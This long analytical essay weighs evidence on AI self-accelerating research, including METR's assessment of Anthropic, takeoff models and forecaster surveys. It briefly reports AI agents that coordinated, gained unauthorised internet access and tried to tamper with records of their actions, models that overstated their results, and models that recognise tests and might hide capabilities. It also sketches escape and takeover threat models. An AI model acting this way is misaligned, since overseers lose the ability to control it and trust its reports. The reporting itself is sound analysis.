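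Ord illustrates this with a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and after four years the computers are infinitely fast. If no doubling can take less than three months, the process instead settles at four doublings a year. Computers would then get 16 times faster every year, which is an enormous but steady rate of growth.

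In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of software takes about two weeks. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more. To double software that quickly, companies would have to train models much faster, get several doublings out of each new model, or keep improving a model after its main training run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that training might keep getting faster, because better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past. Ord expects every kind of improvement to take some minimum time.

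Ord therefore finds it plausible that a takeoff would have several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research and speed up as AI takes over and the generation time falls. It would then continue at a much faster but roughly constant rate of growth, and finally level off without ever becoming near-vertical. A takeoff like this could still be dangerous, because if research went ten times faster and never accelerated further, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

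Ord also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether an explosion happens depends on returns at levels of AI that don't exist yet. An r above 1 today is evidence of an explosion, but r could later fall below 1. So a believer and a sceptic could agree that self-acceleration is under way and still disagree widely about how much time is left.

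### Superintelligence within a year?

The shortest estimates come from extrapolating from the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must already be helping researchers if it has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its assessment.

AI improves through better software and more computing power for training. The growth of training compute has not sped up, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates two to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling labour alone makes software progress only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.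 Because ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, Cotra's rough guess for the current effect is a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

Cotra compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. If the acceleration compounds, with faster researchers building AI that makes them faster still, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project has reached similar dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that during 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers that it would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.

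The factor of ten comes from squaring an estimate, which magnifies any error in it. If software is improving one and a half times as fast as before, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.25 before the adjustment for harder ideas. The square root also makes a fast takeoff harder later on, because with a fixed amount of computing power, making software progress ten times as fast would take a hundred times as much labour.

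### Why a takeoff might be slow or fizzle out

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which is far from Cotra's extrapolation. If each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement one fifth as large, and so on, the total is 1.25 times the original improvement. A loop that weak would give AI research a modest boost but wouldn't cause a takeoff.

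Naam still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with almost any other technology. He doubts an explosion partly because of diminishing returns, the growing resources needed just to keep up the current pace, and the difference between real research and benchmark tasks. He also saw no signs of acceleration when he published the essay in September. METR's November findings undermine that last reason, at least for Anthropic, but not the others.

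Naam illustrates the strength of the loop with a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Citing the same work, Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation are still below the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it with newer systems. So they and Naam agree that the loop is not yet strong enough, but disagree about how quickly that could change.

The need for computing power to run experiments is perhaps the strongest reason to expect a slow takeoff. A company with millions of AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Chan and colleagues leave this constraint out of their calculation but discuss it elsewhere in the paper. The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers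 may learn little from small experiments about what works in the biggest models, but they can already extrapolate from very small ones and might get better at it.

Cotra assumes that experiments and labour matter equally. On that assumption, if computing power for experiments grew as fast as the research workforce in the years Ho and Whitfill studied, labour would account for only half of the λ they measured. That would reduce λ from 1.40 to 0.70 and r to about 0.7. With a fixed stock of chips, progress would then slow down. Companies keep buying chips, so the overall pace need not fall, but the takeoff would depend on a hardware supply that can't double every few weeks.

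Obstacles other than chips could also slow a takeoff. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Companies get around this in mathematics and programming by training AI systems on problems with checkable answers, but in a field like biology the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. Progress could also stall on whichever research tasks prove hardest to automate.

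### What recent evidence says about bottlenecks

Tom Davidson of Forethought, one of Chan's co-authors, asks in *Updates from METR report* (2026) how much the speed-up at Anthropic should change people's minds about an explosion. He breaks the loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

Davidson now thinks that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, and the third a bit stronger. The evidence has only slightly changed his view of the second step, which is affected by compute bottlenecks. Training compute did not grow faster during the speed-up, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. But the speed-up doesn't test the more moderate views he finds more plausible, which hold that limited computing power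 caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

Another possibility is that many algorithmic improvements only work, or work much better, in larger models. Tadepalli reports a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI models with and without specific innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. The scale-independent part grew at a rate of 0.09 a year, about a tenth as fast as research staff. If that is the right rate for a company whose computing power has stopped growing, the loop is about ten times too weak to sustain itself, which is close to Naam's estimate. Other studies put efficiency growth at around 1 a year, so this is one of the largest disagreements in the field.

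METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence against this problem. METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". He adds that even if progress does not keep accelerating, it will become much faster once AI can do all AI research.

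### The window can close first

The earlier examples assumed that slowing the takeoff remains possible until T. It may become impossible much earlier, once AI is so capable that people can no longer enforce a decision to slow down. For example, AI systems with the wrong goals might spread beyond the company's computers or corrupt their own successors. Chan and colleagues point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other, got unauthorised internet access and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. A state or company might also gain so large a lead that nobody else could hold it to an agreement.

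The next table assumes that the window closes once AI has made a certain number of years' worth of progress, measured at the starting pace. It shows when that happens on the 19-month curve, with and without a bottleneck that caps the pace at four times or twice its starting value.

| Progress until the window closes | No cap | Pace capped at 4 times | Pace capped at 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.9 months | 8.9 months | 8.9 months |
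| 2 years | 13.6 months | 13.6 months | 14.9 months |
| 5 years | 18 months | 23 months | 33 months |
| 10 years | 19 months | 38 months | 63 months |

If the dangerous level is one or two years of ordinary progress away, moderate compute bottlenecks and Ord's minimum generation time would both take effect too late to help. If it is ten years away, a bottleneck could extend the window from 19 months to more than five years. So people who disagree about whether growth will run away may be arguing about the wrong thing, unless they expect the danger to come only after many years' worth of progress.

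In the first row, the sceptic who needs 10.7 months of readings would be too late even if slowing AI took no time. In the second row, without a cap, the same sceptic would have about three months left to slow it down.

Chan and colleagues end their paper by warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close." They do not estimate how soon that would happen. They worry that progress would outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare in advance.

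### Slow effects in the wider world

New technology usually takes years to change the economy, which might suggest that a takeoff would last a long time. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far better than people might not speed up technological progress in general very much, because scientific experiments and building supply chains for specialised materials take time, and companies have to comply with regulations.

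None of this slows the loop inside an AI company. Software research needs chips, electricity and researchers, and the researchers can increasingly be AI systems. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research before outsiders see the results. They could even put off developing products for most other kinds of work, expecting a better model to make those products easier to build later. Employment and economic output could then look fairly normal while the time left to slow the takeoff was running out.

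Slow effects do give people more time against some dangers. If AI becomes superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it does at most other things, society has longer to respond, and anyone whose plan needs new factories has to wait for them. But defences can be slow too. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus then spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

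## What can be observed while AI research speeds up?

Jobs and economic output could look normal well into a takeoff, so noticing one early requires watching AI research itself. The closest look so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

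METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, but Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

### The estimate

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

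That interval describes the uncertainty within one analysis. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give the range of 1.1 to 2.9 mentioned earlier, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for this lower estimate. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the rise since then look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the pooled estimate would presumably be the misleading one. Anthropic could also have sped up more than other companies. METR still estimates a doubling overall, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

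A single assessment might almost convince a sceptic that progress has sped up, or leave them very doubtful, depending on which of these ranges they use. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 provides at most 8 nats of evidence that progress has sped up at all. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 provides at most 5 nats if it is a 95% interval, and about 2 if it is an 80% interval. These amounts of evidence would raise a 1% prior probability of a speed-up to at most 97%, 66% and 9% respectively.

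### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause. Before it finished the assessment, METR (2026) wrote in a July note on measuring AI agents that crediting faster progress to AI is difficult because it requires separate estimates of what human research and training compute contributed.

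The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of the total pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that extra help would be 1.2 times the old one. The extra help would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the pace is really only 1.4 times the old one, the same share means progress is about 1.3 times as fast as it would be without the extra help.

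More direct evidence about AI's contribution is also open to interpretation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the same figure into several standard economic models. If the code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, every model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, even though they have the same figure, so more figures of this kind wouldn't necessarily lead them to agree.

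### A step or a loop?

Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, that would not show that the process sustains itself. AI tools could have doubled researchers' productivity once, after which progress would continue at a steady, faster pace. METR's headline figure compares two average rates, so it can't distinguish a one-time gain from a takeoff.

The table shows two hypothetical cases. In the first, the pace of progress jumps to 1.9 times normal in October 2025 and stays there. In the second, a takeoff of the kind described earlier begins on the same date and lasts 15.6 months.

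| Months since October 2025 | Progress after a one-time step | Progress in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 months' worth | 3.3 months' worth |
| 6 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| 12 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| 15 | 28.5 | 51 |

After a year, total progress is almost identical in the two cases, and an observer who measured only the total would report a speed-up of 1.9 in both. But in the second case, progress would by then be running at 4.3 times its normal pace, with less than four months of the takeoff left. The two cases differ most in the middle of the year, by about four months' worth of progress. Evaluators could tell them apart if they had taken accurate measurements during those months.

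Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, fitted several curves to AI progress since 2023, including a hyperbolic one like that in the takeoff example, and checked which best predicted data it had held back. Three of its four measures showed acceleration. The best fit for all three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before.

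That acceleration came from a new way of training models and did not need a feedback loop. The new method can't fully explain Anthropic's recent speed-up, because the first reasoning models came out in late 2024, well inside METR's baseline period. But the earlier acceleration shows that AI progress can speed up sharply and then settle down, and a sceptic would expect that to happen again.

Progress can appear to accelerate even when no individual company is accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks at the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualised 8 in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing by a factor of three to four a year and Anthropic's by about ten. The total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased, an effect that will end once Anthropic dominates the total.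 An index that tracks the best model from any company could also speed up when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

### Who can see the evidence

Much of the acceleration was invisible to outsiders until November. Mowshowitz writes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. Unreleased models no longer fit that account. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

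Anthropic allowed METR to publish the scores but withheld most of the key evidence. It could redact anything that was not already public, and according to METR, it said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could share its highest-level conclusions freely.

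The redactions limit how far the assessment should move an outsider. Suppose an outsider puts the probability of a speed-up caused mainly by AI at 1%, and thinks METR would be 90% likely to report one if it were happening and 20% likely if it were not. Such a report then provides ln(90/20), or about 1.5 nats, of evidence and raises the outsider's probability to about 4%, however strong the redacted evidence was. An insider who also started at 1% but had seen 7 nats of evidence would be above 90%. Both would have reasoned correctly, and the outsider could only become as confident as the insider by seeing the data or by trusting METR more.

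In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using data from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a distinction that matters for Anthropic's own warning threshold.

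A company that is ahead because of its research methods has good commercial reasons to hide them, and arguably good safety reasons too, since publishing them would help everyone else speed up. Those reasons get stronger as the methods improve. Companies are therefore likely to be most secretive about the evidence that would best settle the dispute, especially during a takeoff.

### Discoveries anyone can count

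One way to get around secrecy is to study AI's public output. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, collects records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms, and looks for a change in slope around January 2026.

Security changed most. Developers disclosed six vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by 5 August. For cURL, a tool for transferring data, the count rose from nine in 2025 to 36 in 2026 by late June. But the number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited rose by only 10%, compared with 45% for disclosures, between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Exploitation can lag disclosure by months or years, so this gap may close.

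In mathematics, researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, about twice as many as in January. The number of papers is a poor measure of discoveries, and by August AI had helped settle only three problems on the well-known lists that Cunningham and Rush checked. They called this weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence is stronger now because AI has since solved several of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November.

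Algorithms matter most for self-acceleration, because better algorithms would keep the loop going. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of algorithmic progress. One record is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where AI agents had made five contributions that together account for a fairly small share of the gains. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual rate, with no rating gain credited to AI.

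They suggest several reasons for the difference between fields. People may have spent much more on searching for vulnerabilities, AI may be better at finding them, or the data on other fields may be worse. AI companies may also be finding more efficient algorithms and not disclosing them. Someone who believes in a takeoff will find that last explanation natural, while a sceptic will conclude that AI hasn't helped much in that field. If companies would keep such discoveries secret anyway, the lack of public records should hardly change either person's mind.

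Successes in public contests are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) warned in an April note on the same language-model contest that useful ideas may already be in a model's training data, from public code or published research. An AI agent that sets a record may have reproduced the winning idea from that data instead of inventing it.

### Can AI invent a training method?

Epoch AI tried to test invention directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

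This result is compatible with METR's, despite the apparent contradiction, because METR measured how fast a company full of people and AI systems was improving its models, while Epoch tested what AI could invent by itself. AI that is very good at writing code and running experiments could speed up human researchers a lot without being able to replace them. Epoch's test is therefore only weak evidence against self-acceleration, but better evidence that the two AI systems it tested could not have kept research going on their own. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume that AI can do so.

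Restrictions on the public models may also explain some of the failure. Cunningham and Rush quote Anthropic as saying that it limits Fable 5's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, the 2% would understate what Anthropic's researchers can get from the model.

A test like this also stops working quickly. Epoch tried two newer models, which did better but still did not fully solve the task. Both had already been exposed to the human method, so nobody can tell how much of their improvement came from ability and how much from memory. To measure ability alone, Epoch would need a new discovery that no model has been exposed to.

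### Does the evidence get better or worse?

As progress speeds up, the effect to detect gets larger. This is why most of the evidence arrived late in the worked example with monthly readings. The example assumed that the readings stay equally accurate, which has not been true so far.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the benchmark, which contained few very long tasks. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or nearly 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The error is about twice the eight weeks assumed in the worked example. By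 the earlier formula, doubling the error delays agreement by about a third in a long takeoff.

Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had also begun to saturate, which made the company less confident in August's claim of less than a doubling.

METR has since built harder tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress on tasks with checkable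 answers continued along an exponential trend.

Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but someone has to judge the results, and judges can disagree. Timing an expert on a month-long task takes a month of the expert's time, so evaluators have to guess more of the human times for very long tasks. If models improve faster than evaluators can build new tasks, the measurements will get worse when people most need them.

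*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the benchmarks already mislead. It compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This seriously challenges forecasts based on benchmarks, but the internal figures depend on which tasks employees choose to give to AI, and AI could be speeding up research even if its ability on messy work is low.

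The most direct way to measure AI's contribution is to have people do the same work with and without it. METR did this with software developers in early 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. The follow-up was much harder to interpret. Some developers did not want to work without AI, and a comparison group gets harder to find as AI becomes more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and time records were unreliable for people running several agents at once. METR (2026) thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

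Asking people is not a good substitute. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The informal reports of a twelvefold gain in research labour deserve similar caution.

Models can also recognise tests. A November entry in METR's *Notes* describes AI investigators exploring 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. This mostly makes it harder to agree about danger, since a model might behave well only when it suspects its behaviour is being tested. If models learned to hide what they can do, that would affect measurements of acceleration too.

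### Why the simple timetable fails

The worked example assumed that the believer and the sceptic see the same readings, and their forecasts are guaranteed to merge eventually only if they do. The guarantee doesn't cover an insider who has Anthropic's data and an outsider who has the redacted version.

The evidence also arrives irregularly. METR published its findings twelve weeks after starting work at Anthropic, and twelve weeks is about half of a six-month takeoff. METR also needed Anthropic's cooperation, which the company could refuse next time. Several months without new evidence might then mean either that nothing had changed or that no outsider had been allowed to look.

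The readings are also not independent. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year starts from METR's estimate, and so does Mowshowitz's. Treating METR's assessment and these two extrapolations as three pieces of evidence counts the same benchmark scores three times. Even separately built benchmarks tend to favour tasks with checkable answers, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. Epoch's invention test and the public record of algorithms have different weaknesses, so they are a useful check on the benchmarks, but so far they support acceleration much less clearly.

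Finally, the error may grow as research speeds up, because a measurement that is always two months out of date misses more progress when progress is faster. Suppose the error in the monthly readings starts at eight weeks of ordinary progress and rises in proportion to the pace of AI research. In the three-year takeoff, the sceptic who starts at 1% reaches 90% after 17.6 months instead of 14.6. In the one-year takeoff, the readings provide only 2.7 nats of evidence in total. The believer just passes 90% before the end, while the sceptic never gets beyond 13%.

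## Have believers and sceptics moved closer as evidence came in?

Better measurements bring believers and sceptics closer only if people respond to them, and in 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that most people would not respond in time. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that no event short of a working system will make it common knowledge that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

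Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish held the students back more than doubt about the fire did. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but when it sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave. With AI, he argued, people will always be able to dispute the evidence. He expected disagreement to persist into the last years or months, with researchers protesting that anyone who works with AI knows how limited it is.

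In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace replied that people rarely escape danger through alarms of this kind, even in fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were while a fire alarm rang. Grace thinks concern normally builds gradually. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, and others then find it easier to follow. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it. A commenter on the essay answered that alarms may be rare and that this is the problem, because without them people can't create common knowledge.

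Yudkowsky expects people's uncertainty to stay roughly the same until very late, while Grace expects opinion to drift without any single decisive event. Nobody can confirm Yudkowsky's prediction until AGI arrives, though events could disprove it sooner. Grace's is easier to check because several groups have recorded what people believed at different dates.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes the most direct attempt to bring the two sides together, which took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI, 11 of them sceptical and 11 concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy,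 and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. That is a different question from whether AI research will accelerate itself. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

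The gap between believers and sceptics shrank from 5.8 to 5.3 nats in log-odds, and even this small change overstates how much participants persuaded one another. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, which brought them closer to the sceptics. Three of the six did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

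Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. They started from different pictures of the world. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, though real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would have shifted their views.

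The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one person from each camp, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

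There is a mathematical reason to expect low figures. If people are consistent, their present probability equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 1% who sees a 20% chance of some worrying event. If it happens, the sceptic moves to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, to 0.41%, so the average is still 1%. The event would raise this person's log-odds by about 1.2 nats, and at least half of the participants had found a question roughly this informative. But someone at 0.12% would need a rise of almost nine nats to reach 90%, or about seven events of that strength.

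The camps also picked different cruxes. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Research that answers one side's questions might therefore not change the other side's views.

AI sceptics don't seem unusually stubborn. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, in adversarial collaborations in general, about 34% of participants said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory.

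### The same people, nine months apart

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a panel that it questions every month, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Its members include computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they estimated for the second time how much AI will have changed society by 2040. They used a scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

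| Group | Average answer, summer 2025 | Average answer, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. At this pace, the public would need almost nine years to reach the experts' present average.

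The averages don't show how much individual answers changed in both directions. Over the nine months, about 15% of participants raised their answer by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Some people apparently saw the same AI progress as everyone else and came to think AI would matter less than they had expected.

In the 2026 survey, experts gave an 11% chance that AI would reach level 10, and superforecasters gave 8.5%, a gap of 0.3 nats in log-odds. The gap in 2023 was 5.3 nats, but on a different question, so the comparison is loose. The choice of participants probably accounts for part of the difference, since the institute picked people in 2023 because they disagreed.

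Sceptics have also had more surprises to respond to. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts somewhat less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, only two more than earlier models had solved between them.

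The superforecasters had been further off than the experts, so they had more reason to revise their forecasts, and they revised them about twice as much. By spring 2026 they expected faster progress than the experts on one of METR's measures. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The public had also badly underestimated progress but hardly changed its forecasts, perhaps because many people never learned how the earlier ones had turned out.

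This looks more like the gradual build-up Grace describes than like a group sitting still in a smoke-filled room. But it is slow, and it concerns AI's importance, which is easier to accept than an intelligence explosion. Experts and superforecasters also agree about danger if the claim is broad enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both groups think a major AI-driven harm is more likely than not by 2050.

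### After METR's assessment

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, recorded its views in August 2026 and revised them in November, five days after METR published its assessment.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when AI would become so good that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

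| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three thought it could happen very soon. They disagreed mainly about how long it might take if it didn't.

In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected AI to reach a harder milestone, replacing a company's human researchers, during 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. AI that can replace researchers can presumably replace software engineers too, so Lifland's median for programming must have moved at least about two years earlier in under three months.

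Their method calls for some caution because it relies on a small and unusual fraction of their model's runs. They calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, and in those the median date for the research milestone was February 2027. A simpler extrapolation, which assumes no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates up to mid-2028.

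When a result is very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, but the measurement may also be too high. If the true speed-up at Anthropic were only 1.3, AI's contribution would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the forecasters would have much less to explain.

Paul Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slowed development. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Yudkowsky had guessed that, shortly before the end, people might find it socially acceptable to say that AGI was ten years off. A member of OpenAI's board, speaking as a private citizen, can now talk publicly about superintelligence within a year, so either the social barrier was weaker than Yudkowsky thought or the end is close.

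Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He complains that people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own acceleration. If he is right, METR's assessment was partly an alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, something respectable to point to. But companies have reasons to exaggerate, so an outsider's confirmation is also evidence.

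Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but he still believes that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. He had argued this for a year and a half before changing his forecast. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. He now thinks this limitation matters less for AI research, because researchers can check their progress against measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

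Several readers were not persuaded. Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure is most of the work of building AGI. Another reader, who uses AI every day at work, reported seeing nothing like what Patel described, an objection almost identical to the one Yudkowsky predicted.

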